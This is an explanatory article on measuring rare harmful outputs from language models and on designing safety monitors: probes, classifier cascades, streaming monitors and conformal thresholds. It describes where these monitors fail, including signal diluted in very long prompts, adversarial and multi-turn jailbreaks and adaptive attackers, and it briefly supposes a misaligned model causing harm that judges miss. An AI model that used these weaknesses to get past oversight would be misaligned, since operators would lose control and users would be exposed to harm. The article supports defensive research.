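If 1 percent of evaluation requests exceed the level, the chance that at least one of 100 new requests exceeds it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. These forecasts closely matched the simulated deployment. But the random split put paraphrases of almost every request in both sets, so the new requests were mostly rewordings of evaluation requests. The formula also assigns zero probability to anything worse than the worst evaluation request, while the Gumbel-tail method extrapolates beyond it.

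### Other ways to reach rare outputs

Wu and Hilton's earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), studied the narrower problem of estimating how often random prompts make one chosen token the model's most probable next token. The randomness came only from the prompt, whereas Angell and colleagues fix the prompt and study the randomness of the answer. According to the description in Pernice and Aranguri's proposal, importance sampling performed best on Wu and Hilton's problem too.

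*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a Markov chain, a sequence of samples in which each is made by modifying the last. The method cuts an answer short, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result using a rule that favours unusual scores. It runs chains that favour these scores to different degrees, then combines them statistically to estimate how often the original model produces each score.

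Dorman and colleagues tested the method on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, estimating how often it produces text that is very hard to read. The method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than 4.2 million ordinary samples could detect. Many of the least readable stories repeated one syllable dozens of times, so they suggest repeated tokens as a proxy signal that takes little compute to check and that an operator could watch while the model writes.

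Readability changes gradually from one version of a story to the next, so it can guide the chain. A judge that only distinguishes refusals from harmful answers can't do this, and Dorman and colleagues say that such rare properties need a smoother proxy. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the Markov chain method found no examples of events with probabilities below about 0.00001, even with a score to guide it.

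Pernice and Aranguri, of MIT and the AI company Goodfire, propose blending a model's scores for each next token with those of a less safe variant. A number α sets the proportions, from α = 0 for the less safe variant alone to α = 1 for the original model alone. They found that once the rate of harmful answers is below 50 percent, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. The tester measures the rate at values of α where harmful answers are still common, then extends the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

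For example, if the rate is 10 percent at α = 0.7 and 1 percent at α = 0.8, the line predicts 0.01 percent at α = 1. This prediction is sensitive to sampling error. With 100 answers at each point, a rate of 1 percent could easily produce two harmful answers instead of one, which would raise the prediction to 0.08 percent. The procedure reduces this error by fitting more than two points when possible. But if the true relation is curved, taking more samples at the same points will not correct the prediction, whereas importance sampling approaches the true value as the sample grows.

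The researchers claim that their method needs up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, but this refers to ranking prompts, not measuring the probabilities themselves. They took requests that the model Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100 and tried to predict which ones would get at least one harmful answer in 100,000. Their method matched ordinary sampling's AUROC, which measures only ranking, with a thirtieth of the samples. It also ranked prompts better than importance sampling did, but the importance sampling used the less safe variant directly, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues recommend.

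### When the judge is wrong

All of these methods estimate how often the judge calls an answer harmful, so they count its false alarms as harm. If p = 0.0001, a judge that catches every harmful answer but also flags one harmless answer in 1,000 gives a measured probability of about 0.0011, which is 11 times too high. Taking more samples reduces the random error in this estimate but does not correct the error from false alarms.

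Mistakes about refusals are especially damaging in importance sampling. In the ideal case, half of the altered model's answers are harmless, compared with nearly all of the original's, so each harmless answer has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one of them among 500 samples, the error adds 2/500, or 0.004, to the estimate, which is 40 times the true probability.

False alarms could also inflate the results for the five models. If the judge flagged one refusal in 10,000, it would find harm at least once for 63 percent of requests even if the model always refused. The lower figure for Olmo-3-7B, 17.9 percent, suggests that the judge makes fewer mistakes than that on this model's answers. If false alarms were spread evenly over the requests, a rate above about one in 50,000 would have produced a higher figure. The judge may make more mistakes on the other models' answers, though.

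The estimate also depends on the definition of harm. The judge scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and Angell and colleagues count 0.75 or more as harmful. One answer they print, which scored exactly 0.75, offers "general information" about fake passports and warns that making one is illegal. A higher threshold would exclude it and lower the estimate.

If the tester loosens the definition of harmful output after sampling, they may need a new altered model for importance sampling. In Liu and colleagues' story test, lowering the toxicity limit from 5 to 3 raised the true probability from about 0.004 percent to 0.029 percent. Angell and colleagues' method estimated only 0.012 percent when it reused the samples drawn for the old limit, because its altered model had concentrated on the most toxic stories. The method that samples only from the original model was off by 1 to 14 percent.

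Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges are fallible and that a capable misaligned model might do harm in ways a judge does not recognise. Importance sampling would then miss that harm, just as ordinary sampling would.

### Access to the model

Importance sampling requires each model's probability of writing each answer, and Angell and colleagues' method also requires the model's weights to make the altered copy. A developer has all of this for its own model, but an outside tester usually has it only for open models. Interpolation requires a less safe variant of the model and both models' scores for every possible next token.

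The basic Markov chain method needs only the model's answers, so Dorman and colleagues suggest that outsiders could use it through a commercial interface. The interface would have to let them cut off an answer and have the model continue from that point.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a method that requires only sending prompts and reading the replies. They tested two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, this way. The method generates artificial prompts from random numbers, takes one greedy answer to each, and estimates how often the answer is excessively long or, for open models, repetitive. Eshra and colleagues say that the results can be used to compare models but do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

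## Activation probes that decide what a costlier classifier reads

Sampling hundreds of answers to measure one prompt is feasible in a test, but not for every message a chatbot receives. In live use, a company can instead have a second language model, trained as a classifier, read each conversation once, but this still takes a lot of computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen Claude 3.5 Sonnet's conversations adds about 25 percent to the computation required. An activation probe needs far less computation to produce a first score, so the company can run the classifier only on the conversations the probe flags.

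### From activations to a score

A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for the next layer to work on. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, has 80 layers with 8,192 activations per token. The activations encode much of the meaning of the text so far, and a simple weighted sum can often extract it. A linear probe takes the activations a from one layer, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds up the results and a constant:

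z = w · a + b.

The function 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) then converts z into a number between 0 and 1. A z of −3 becomes 0.05, and a z of 2 becomes 0.88. This number looks like a probability, but it may not be calibrated. The developer learns the weights from labelled examples, usually by logistic regression.

A conversation has many tokens, so the developer also needs a rule for combining their scores, such as taking the average or the highest. An *attention probe* has a second set of weights that determines how much each token counts towards the average, so a few informative tokens can outweigh the rest.

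A probe adds little computation because the company already has to compute the activations to generate the reply. For one token of Llama-3.3-70B, the probe's weighted sum takes about 8,000 multiplications and as many additions. A separate classifier with 8 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion per token. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) base their claim of a million-fold saving in computation on this comparison, in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their preferred probe has two sets of weights, so a consistent count gives a saving nearer 500,000-fold, but the probe's computation is negligible either way. Only a company that already runs the monitored model gets this saving, because anyone else would have to run all 70 billion parameters to obtain the activations.

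### How costs and misses combine

In a two-stage monitor, the probe scores everything and passes a share q of the cases to the classifier. The expected cost per case is

c_probe + q × c_classifier.

Suppose the main model uses 100 units of compute per conversation, the classifier 25 and the probe 0.1. If the probe passes 5 percent of conversations to the classifier, monitoring uses an average of 0.1 + 0.05 × 25 = 1.35 units per conversation, instead of the 25 needed to run the classifier on every conversation. When harm is rare, nearly all the conversations passed on are harmless, so the fraction passed on is almost equal to the probe's false-alarm rate. The operator can therefore set the probe's threshold by deciding how much compute the classifier should use.

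The classifier can't catch a harmful conversation that the probe misses, because it only receives the conversations the probe flags. Suppose the probe flags 95 percent of harmful conversations and the classifier catches 90 percent of those. The detection rate is then 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 percent. Of every 1,000 harmful conversations, the probe misses 50 and the classifier misses another 95. Even a perfect classifier could not raise the detection rate above 95 percent.

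These figures use the classifier's detection rate on the cases it receives, which may differ from its rate on all cases. If the classifier alone would catch 90 percent of all harmful conversations, the combined rate can range from 85 percent (if the classifier would have caught everything the probe misses) to 90 percent (if it would have missed all of those conversations too).

False-alarm rates multiply in the same way, and the resulting drop in false alarms is the main benefit of a second stage. If the probe passes on 5 percent of harmless conversations and the classifier flags 1 percent of those, the overall false-alarm rate is 0.05 percent. In the earlier example of a million conversations, 10 of them harmful, the classifier reads about 50,000 and flags about 509, of which 8 or 9 are harmful, so precision is still only 1.7 percent.

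### A probe for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. A request for medical advice may qualify even if the answer is harmless, so a positive result from a probe doesn't mean the output was harmful.

The researchers had GPT-4o write about 8,000 training examples in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, in four languages and several tones. They removed ambiguous examples and those that a simple word count could classify. They then trained the probes on activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on about 6,500 texts from six other data sets. Five consist of human-written material, such as medical records, conversations with chatbots and posts about mental health, and the sixth is synthetic.

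The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 across the six sets, which was better than classifiers built on models with 1 billion parameters and similar to those built on models with 8 to 12 billion. Llama-3.3-70B did better when simply prompted to classify the text, but the paper gives two different averages for that method, 0.929 and 0.970.

GPT-4o also labelled the test texts. The test was easier than live monitoring because the researchers again discarded ambiguous texts and balanced every set so that half of the texts were high-stakes. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43 percent of high-stakes texts and the best language-model classifier caught 55 percent. On balanced data, about 98 percent of the probe's alerts would be correct. If the same rates applied to a harm found in 10 of a million conversations, the probe would catch about 4 of them and raise about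 10,000 false alarms.

McKenzie and colleagues conclude that their probes and most of the classifiers could not be used alone where a false alarm affects a user. They suggest using the probe as a first filter with a false-alarm rate of 20 to 40 percent. The classifier would then read at least 20 to 40 percent of the traffic. By the cost formula, the monitor would use only 2.5 to 5 times less compute than running the classifier on everything, compared with about a million times less for the probe alone.

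Single words caused some of the probe's errors. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Adding labelled texts from the same source as the test data improved the probe considerably. As few as 32 helped, and with more the probe outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Beach managers similarly get better predictions by fitting an equation to local samples.

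### Routing the cases nearest the median

The researchers also tested a two-stage monitor. They ranked all the texts by probe score and sent the k percent nearest the median, rather than the highest-scoring texts, to a language-model classifier. With k = 10, these are the texts between the 45th and 55th percentiles. Their final score was the average of the probe and classifier scores, and the other texts kept their probe score.

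They wanted the classifier to read the cases where the probe was least certain, which for a calibrated probe would be those with scores near 0.5. Their probes were poorly calibrated and mostly gave scores that were too low, so they chose cases with scores near the median instead. Finding the median requires only recent scores, not labels. In some combinations, the two-stage monitor performed as well as the classifier alone while using a third to a half of the compute.

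This choice makes sense on a balanced test set. Half of the texts are high-stakes, so if the probe ranks them well, the median falls close to the boundary between the two classes. But when harm is rare, the median conversation is harmless. With k = 10 percent and a million conversations, the classifier would read 100,000 from the middle of the ranking. If the probe had ranked all 10 harmful conversations in the top 1 percent, the classifier would read none of them unless k exceeded 98 percent.

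The detection rate would then depend entirely on the probe. The classifier could still add false alarms, because a high score from it would raise the average for a harmless conversation. If the probe instead passed on the top-scoring 1 percent, the classifier would read only 10,000 conversations, including all 10 harmful ones. McKenzie and colleagues tried passing on the highest scores, but found that the median rule worked more consistently on their balanced data. They would not recommend the median rule for a deployed system, where a high-stakes score would itself prompt further checks.

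### Reusing the layers of Claude

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to reduce the 25 percent overhead of an earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). That system used two classifiers, one for users' prompts and one for the model's answers, both trained on synthetic data generated from a written "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden content. The new study covered only prompts about biological weapons.

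The researchers compared probes with classifiers of several sizes and with a copy of the main model in which they retrained only the last layer, so it shares all the earlier layers' computation with the main model. They trained each on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. The harmful test cases were about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous questions and about 2,500 prompts that external red-teamers had written to get past the earlier safeguards. They calculated the area under the ROC curve only for false-alarm rates from 0.1 to 10 percent, on a logarithmic scale, because this is the range that matters for rare harm.

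The copy with one retrained layer performed about as well as a separate classifier that needs 25 percent of the main model's computation. Retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear improvement. The best probes were comparable to classifiers that need between 2 and 9 percent. A probe that averaged over all tokens did worse than the smallest classifier, which needs 0.6 percent.

In the two-stage tests, the second stage was a fully retrained copy of the main model, which used 100 units of compute per prompt. Adding a lighter first stage to choose which prompts it read cut total compute by more than a factor of ten without significantly reducing performance. The retrained layer was generally the better first stage, but the probe was better when the average budget was below 5 units per prompt, because it left more compute for the second stage. The researchers kept the true compute figures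 confidential and used illustrative values of 4.25 units for the retrained layer and 0.1 for the probe. With a budget of 5 units, the retrained layer leaves enough to pass on 0.75 percent of prompts, and the probe leaves enough for 4.9 percent.

The red-teamers had been attacking other classifiers on other Claude models, so their prompts do not show how well the probes would withstand a direct attack. The selection of prompts also favours easy cases, because the researchers included a red-team prompt only if the earlier system's answer classifier had judged the response harmful. The test therefore left out any prompt whose harmful answer that classifier had missed.

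### A two-stage monitor on live traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic system that combines a probe with a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Both score the answer together with the prompt as the model writes. The system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The probe reads activations from every layer. The researchers changed its training to suit continuous scoring. One high score is enough to interrupt an answer, so they averaged the score over 16 consecutive tokens so that a single odd token would not cause a false alarm. Each training example had only one label for the whole exchange, although a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. They therefore gave most weight to the highest-scoring tokens, which avoids penalising the probe for low scores in a harmless opening.

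If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the classifier reads the exchange too. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's z plus 0.45 times the classifier's z. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, and in tests on about 7,000 stored red-team exchanges, the combination outperformed either alone. But on its own, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

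From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which records what a system would have done without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05 percent of queries. The table compares this system with three other designs from the same paper.

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Refusals on live traffic | Serious vulnerabilities found by red-teamers |
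|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| One classifier reading both | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The two-stage system with a probe uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single classifier in the second row. Sending only 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage cuts compute about 18-fold, and much of the remaining saving comes from a newer classifier that takes less compute to run. The first stage has to use very little compute because it reads all the traffic. In the third row, the first stage is a small classifier that uses about a third as much compute as the larger one, so it accounts for 77 percent of the total even though only about a tenth of the traffic goes further.

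Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05 percent refusal rate with the 0.38 percent that Sharma and colleagues reported. The probe did not produce this improvement, since the second and third systems in the table refused even fewer queries. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of the refused queries were harmful, so precision is unknown, although the false-alarm rate can hardly be above 0.05 percent.

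Live traffic also cannot show how many harmful queries the system missed, because no slow test checked the queries it let through. The evidence on misses comes from red-teaming. A serious vulnerability here is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions. Red-teamers found one in an estimated 1,736 hours of work, and no attack succeeded on all eight questions. The rate per query is the lowest in the table, but a single event is very weak evidence. If the system were as vulnerable as the one in the third row, 198,000 independent queries would reveal at most one vulnerability about 48 percent of the time. At the first system's rate, the figure would still be about 12 percent.

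### Cyber-misuse and very long prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested probes on a different harm. The probes were meant to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, which is difficult because legitimate security work often involves similar requests. The researchers used separate data for training, choosing thresholds and testing, and deliberately made the test data different from the rest.

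They chose each probe's alert threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of 2. It may look as though they considered a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss, but these weights apply to rates, not to individual errors. With base rate b, miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, the expected cost per prompt is

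b × m × c_FN + (1 − b) × f × c_FP.

Matching this to 5m + 50f gives

c_FN / c_FP = (5/50) × (1 − b) / b.

If 10 prompts in a million are attacks, the weights imply that missing an attack is about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm on ordinary traffic. The weights would make the two errors equally bad only if about 9 percent of prompts were attacks.

The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts because training on long ones took 22 times the resources. But Gemini accepts up to about a million tokens, and the long harmless prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000. The table gives error rates for a language-model classifier and five probes.

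| Monitor | False alarms: ordinary short prompts | False alarms: long prompts | Missed: short attacks | Missed: long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Rolling attention probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
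| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% |

The linear probe fails on long attacks because averaging over all tokens dilutes the signal from the harmful ones. Suppose a harmful passage has 500 tokens that each score 10, and all other tokens score −1. The average is 4.5 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but about −0.99 in one of 900,000, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. An attention probe gives the harmful tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of others can still outweigh them. Kramár and colleagues say at one point that the attention probe raises too many alerts on long prompts, but by their own counts it raised no false alarms and missed 88 percent of attacks.

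Taking the highest token score avoids dilution but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in a million scores too high, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59 percent chance. One probe that took the maximum for each of 20 sets of weights caught every long attack but raised false alarms on 82 percent of long harmless prompts.

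As a compromise, the rolling attention probe calculates an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. Averaging reduces the influence of a single stray token, and text outside a window doesn't affect that window's average. Without training on long prompts, this probe did nearly as well on them as the attention probe trained on them. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, produced a related design that also uses maxima. The differences between the best designs were not statistically significant.

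Anthropic's 2025 probes used a similar remedy, a moving average in which each new token gets half the weight and the weight of earlier tokens shrinks quickly. On Google's data, a linear probe with this kind of average missed only 1.7 percent of long attacks but raised false alarms on 13.6 percent of long harmless prompts.

### Adversarial prompts and the second stage

All the monitors had higher miss rates on at least some prompts designed to evade safeguards. On a large set built from publicly known jailbreaks, the rolling attention probe missed 2.4 percent and prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7 percent. On 431 adversarial prompts generated for the study, the probe missed 42.5 percent and Flash missed 20.7 percent. The probe also missed 26 percent of attacks spread over several conversation turns, compared with 13.5 percent for Flash. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods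 do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

These rates depend heavily on the threshold. The researchers first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the monitors were missing too many attacks. With the original weight, the rolling attention probe raised false alarms on 0.2 percent of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.7 percent under the final weight. But it missed 16.7 percent of short attacks instead of 8.6 percent, and 69.6 percent of the generated adversarial prompts instead of 42.5 percent.

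The Google team's two-stage monitor treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, raises an alert if it is above an upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. The researchers chose both thresholds using labelled validation data, so the band between them covers the scores where the language model's judgment reduces errors, regardless of the median score in the traffic. Prompts that score above the upper threshold get no second check. If 0.1 percent of harmless prompts scored that high, a million harmless prompts would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

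At its best setting, the monitor had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. The paper gives two figures for the share of prompts sent to Flash at this setting, 8 percent and about 3 percent. It also reports that a two-stage monitor can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost, which would mean sending Flash at most 2 percent of prompts if they are of average length. The confidence intervals are wide and mostly overlap, so the savings are better established than the gain in accuracy. Google has since deployed probes on Gemini, but the paper gives no error rates from live traffic.

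A monitor can also use more computation on harder inputs without a second language model. According to Kramár and colleagues, *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield et al., 2025) does this with a series of probes that require increasing amounts of computation. The first is a weighted sum of activations, and the later ones add terms for combinations of activations. A probe that used every pair of 8,192 activations would compute about 34 million products per token, which is still far less computation than a classifier with 8 billion parameters would need.

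## Predicting an unsafe answer while it is being written

A chatbot usually shows its answer to the user while the model is still writing it. To stop a harmful answer in time, a monitor has to raise an alert before the answer is finished, so it can't wait for the slow test, which judges the complete answer. The monitor's *early-warning time* is how far into the answer it raises the alert, usually given as a share of the full length.

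Two systems from 2026 predict whether an answer will be unsafe while it is being written. ProbGuard estimates the probability that the answer will turn out unsafe, so it aims to be calibrated in the forecaster's sense. The CRC Monitor sets an alert threshold on an existing classifier's scores to limit false alarms, which is calibration in the engineer's sense.

### Sixteen ways to finish an answer

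The same opening can lead to a harmful answer or a harmless one, because the model picks each token partly at random. *ProbGuard* (2026) therefore cut each answer short after its first few tokens, had the model finish it 16 times, and had a judge label each version. The training target is the share of unsafe versions, so 4 unsafe versions out of 16 give a target of 0.25. In effect, this is an elicitation probability for a prompt together with the first words of the answer. *ProbGuard* then trained language models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters to predict the target directly, so the monitor doesn't have to sample continuations in live use.

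In the main tests, ProbGuard makes its prediction after ten tokens. It uses the probabilities that the monitored model gave to its most likely next tokens at each step. Suppose an answer starts with "Sure", which had a probability of 55 percent, while "Sorry" had 40 percent. The probabilities show that the model almost refused, which a reader couldn't tell from the text alone. ProbGuard can monitor models with different internal structures, whereas an activation probe works only on the model it was trained for.

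A target based on 16 continuations is imprecise. If the true probability is p, the target's standard error is √(p(1 − p)/16), which is 12.5 percentage points at p = 0.5, 7.5 points at p = 0.1 and 2.5 points at p = 0.01. The smallest target above zero is 1/16, or 6.25 percent. An opening with a 1 percent risk gets a target of zero about 85 percent of the time. A target of zero is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a risk of up to 17 percent.

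To check whether 16 continuations were enough, the developers compared the results with those from 128, using answers by Qwen3-8B, an open model, to prompts from a public safety data set called PKU. The safe-or-unsafe decision differed from the one with 128 continuations in 5.6 percent of cases with 8 continuations, 3.6 percent with 16, and 0.8 percent with 64.

A decision flips when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, which rarely happens unless the true probability is close to it. With a threshold of 0.5, a 16-sample estimate would reach the threshold about 28 percent of the time for an opening with a 40 percent risk, but less than 1 percent of the time for one with a 20 percent risk. The low flip rate therefore mainly shows that few openings were near the threshold. The two estimates differed by 7.1 percentage points (root mean square). If the 16 continuations were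 among the 128, this implies a standard error of about 7.6 points for the 16-sample estimate.

Training partly averages out this sampling error, because a model trained on many similar openings learns their average target, but it can't average out the judge's mistakes. The judge, CalibEval, caught 94.4 percent of the unsafe answers in the PKU data and wrongly flagged 5.8 percent of the safe ones. At those rates, an opening that never leads to harm has an average target of 5.8 percent. GPT-5 would have been a worse judge by the data set's labels, since it flagged 41.4 percent of the safe answers. It also took about 36 minutes to judge 1,000 answers, compared with 5 seconds for CalibEval.

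### Good probabilities, unknown false alarms

The developers measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the target. Across three monitored models and three data sets, ProbGuard's largest version averaged 0.029, compared with 0.142 for Qwen3Guard-stream, the best of 13 other monitors. The square roots of these scores give typical errors of 17 and 38 percentage points. On expected calibration error, which groups similar predictions and compares each group's average with its average target, the figures were 0.037 and 0.131.

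The targets come from CalibEval's labels, so these scores can't reveal mistakes that ProbGuard learned from CalibEval. The comparison also favours ProbGuard because most existing monitors learn yes-or-no labels instead of probabilities. Most of the improvement seems to come from the targets. On Qwen3-8B's answers to the PKU prompts, the standard version had a Brier score of 0.0141, a version that read tokens instead of the full probabilities scored 0.0159, and Qwen3Guard-stream scored 0.1151. Waiting longer helped little, with the score falling from 0.0174 after five tokens to 0.0157 after twenty.

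ProbGuard also stopped most jailbreaks. Six attack methods succeeded against an unprotected Qwen3-8B in an average of 46 percent of attempts. ProbGuard reduced that to 0.75 percent, and Llama-Guard3, the next best monitor, reduced it to 2.4 percent.

But *ProbGuard* reports no false-alarm rate on harmless prompts, so it is unclear whether ProbGuard recognises attacks better than Llama-Guard3 or simply stops more answers. A monitor that stopped every answer would have reduced the attackers' success to zero. The developers set each monitor's threshold to maximise F1, which combines precision and detection rate, on a separate part of the PKU data. That threshold depends on the base rate of harm in those data and could produce far too many alerts where harm is rare.

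The results again show that a monitor can estimate probabilities well without having a good threshold. Qwen3Guard-stream had the best Brier score among the other monitors but let 9.4 percent of attacks succeed. Llama-Guard3 had a worse Brier score, more than twice as high, but stopped far more attacks.

### Why one answer gives many chances for a false alarm

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) starts from the threshold at which a monitor stops a model. A separate model, the verifier, scores the unfinished answer after each step, such as a line of reasoning or a turn in a conversation. A higher score means the result is more likely to be correct or safe. The monitor stops the model the first time a score falls below the threshold λ. Conformal risk control (CRC) is the rule that sets λ.

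As with a probe that takes the highest token score, each extra step is another chance for a false alarm. The scores of neighbouring steps are usually correlated, so the false-alarm rate per step isn't enough to calculate the rate for a whole answer.

Schirmer and colleagues therefore count a whole harmless answer as one false alarm if any of its scores falls below λ. This depends only on the lowest score, so they can reduce each answer in the calibration set to that score. This requires no assumption about how the steps are related. An operator can treat an agent's whole task the same way, as Gao does.

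### At most nine false alarms in 999 answers

To set the threshold, the operator collects n harmless answers and finds the lowest score in each. Let k be the number of answers whose lowest score is below λ, and let ε be the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. The calibration loss is k/n, the share of these answers that would trigger an alert. Conformal risk control adjusts it for sample size and requires

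n/(n + 1) × k/n + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

which simplifies to

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

The rule counts the next harmless answer as a false alarm in advance. The operator uses the highest λ that meets the condition, because a higher threshold catches more unsafe answers.

With 999 harmless answers and a target of 1 percent, k + 1 can be at most 10, so conformal risk control allows at most 9 false alarms. The highest permitted threshold is the tenth-lowest of the 999 numbers. Requiring only that k/n be at most 1 percent would also allow 9 false alarms here, but with 1,000 answers it would allow 10. Conformal risk control would still allow only 9, because 10 false alarms would give 11/1,001, which is just over 1 percent.

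This works because a new harmless answer causes a false alarm only if its lowest score is below the tenth-lowest of the other 999, which puts it among the lowest 10 of the 1,000. If each of the 1,000 answers is equally likely to be the new one, the probability of this is 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent. Ties can only reduce this probability.

The argument also works for losses between 0 and 1, such as the share of a harmless answer that the user loses. If the operator knew the new answer's loss at every threshold, they could pick the highest threshold at which the average loss of all n + 1 answers is at most ε. Each answer is equally likely to be the new one, so the new answer's expected loss at that threshold would be the average loss, which is at most ε. The actual rule uses the largest possible loss for the new answer, so its threshold is never higher than that one. Because the loss never falls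 as the threshold rises, the new answer's expected loss under the actual rule is also at most ε.

This proof requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. A loss that combines false alarms and misses doesn't meet this condition, because raising the threshold adds false alarms but removes misses. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof into two steps and shows that the second depends only on the method's stability, meaning roughly that one extra case has little effect on the result. The guarantee can therefore extend to other losses if the method is stable enough.

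The rule also sets a minimum sample size. Even with no false alarms in the calibration set, 1/(n + 1) must be at most ε, so a 1 percent target requires at least 99 harmless answers. *ConfGuard* (2026) applies the same method to agents that predict engine failures. With only 50 engines for calibration and a 1 percent target, the threshold became infinite and the monitor never intervened. In the earlier example of 10 harmful conversations in a million, a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 111,000 would make half of the alerts real. Certifying that rate would take about 111,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

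### What the guarantee covers

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the 1 percent false-alarm rate is an average over both the random choice of calibration data and the random new case. An operator who calibrates once may therefore get a threshold with a higher rate. With 999 answers and 9 permitted false alarms, about 46 percent of calibration sets produce a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 1 percent. For one set in 20, the true rate is above about 1.6 percent.

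Schirmer and colleagues also test a version with a stronger guarantee. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate and chooses the highest threshold at which this bound is at most ε. The calibration set then has a probability of at least 1 − δ of producing a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is at most ε. This approach comes from *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021), which recommends the exact binomial bound when each case either is or isn't an error. With 999 answers, a 1 percent target and δ = 5 percent, that bound allows 4 false alarms instead of 9. The minimum sample rises from 99 harmless answers to 299. The stricter threshold will usually miss more unsafe answers, but it suits an operator who will calibrate once and use the same threshold for months.

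The average guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that swapping past and new cases would not change their joint distribution. The new answer is therefore equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 ranks. Bates and colleagues make the stronger assumption that all cases are independent draws from one distribution. Neither guarantee requires an accurate verifier. If the verifier's scores were random, the false-alarm rate would still be within the target, but the monitor would detect few unsafe answers.

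As with any fixed threshold, the false-alarm rate changes only when the harmless answers change. Suppose 2 percent of harmless answers are about chemistry, and 30 percent of those cause false alarms, compared with 0.4 percent of the rest, for an overall rate of about 1 percent. If chemistry grows to 10 percent of harmless answers, the overall rate rises to about 3.4 percent, and the operator would need to update the threshold. Even before this change, the monitor cut off 30 percent of harmless chemistry answers while meeting its overall target.

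Wrong labels in the calibration set can also make the monitor miss more harmful answers. If nine harmful answers with very low scores had been labelled harmless, they would use up all nine permitted false alarms, and the threshold would be set lower than necessary.

### Mathematics and harmful content

Schirmer and colleagues compared their monitor with a more elaborate method, *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025). E-valuator estimates how many times more common the sequence of scores so far is in failed answers than in successful ones, and raises an alert when this ratio is high enough. If the ratio were known exactly, a threshold of 1/ε would keep the false-alarm rate within ε for answers of any length, so a 20 percent target would need a threshold of 5. Because the ratio is only estimated, Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold from calibration data instead.

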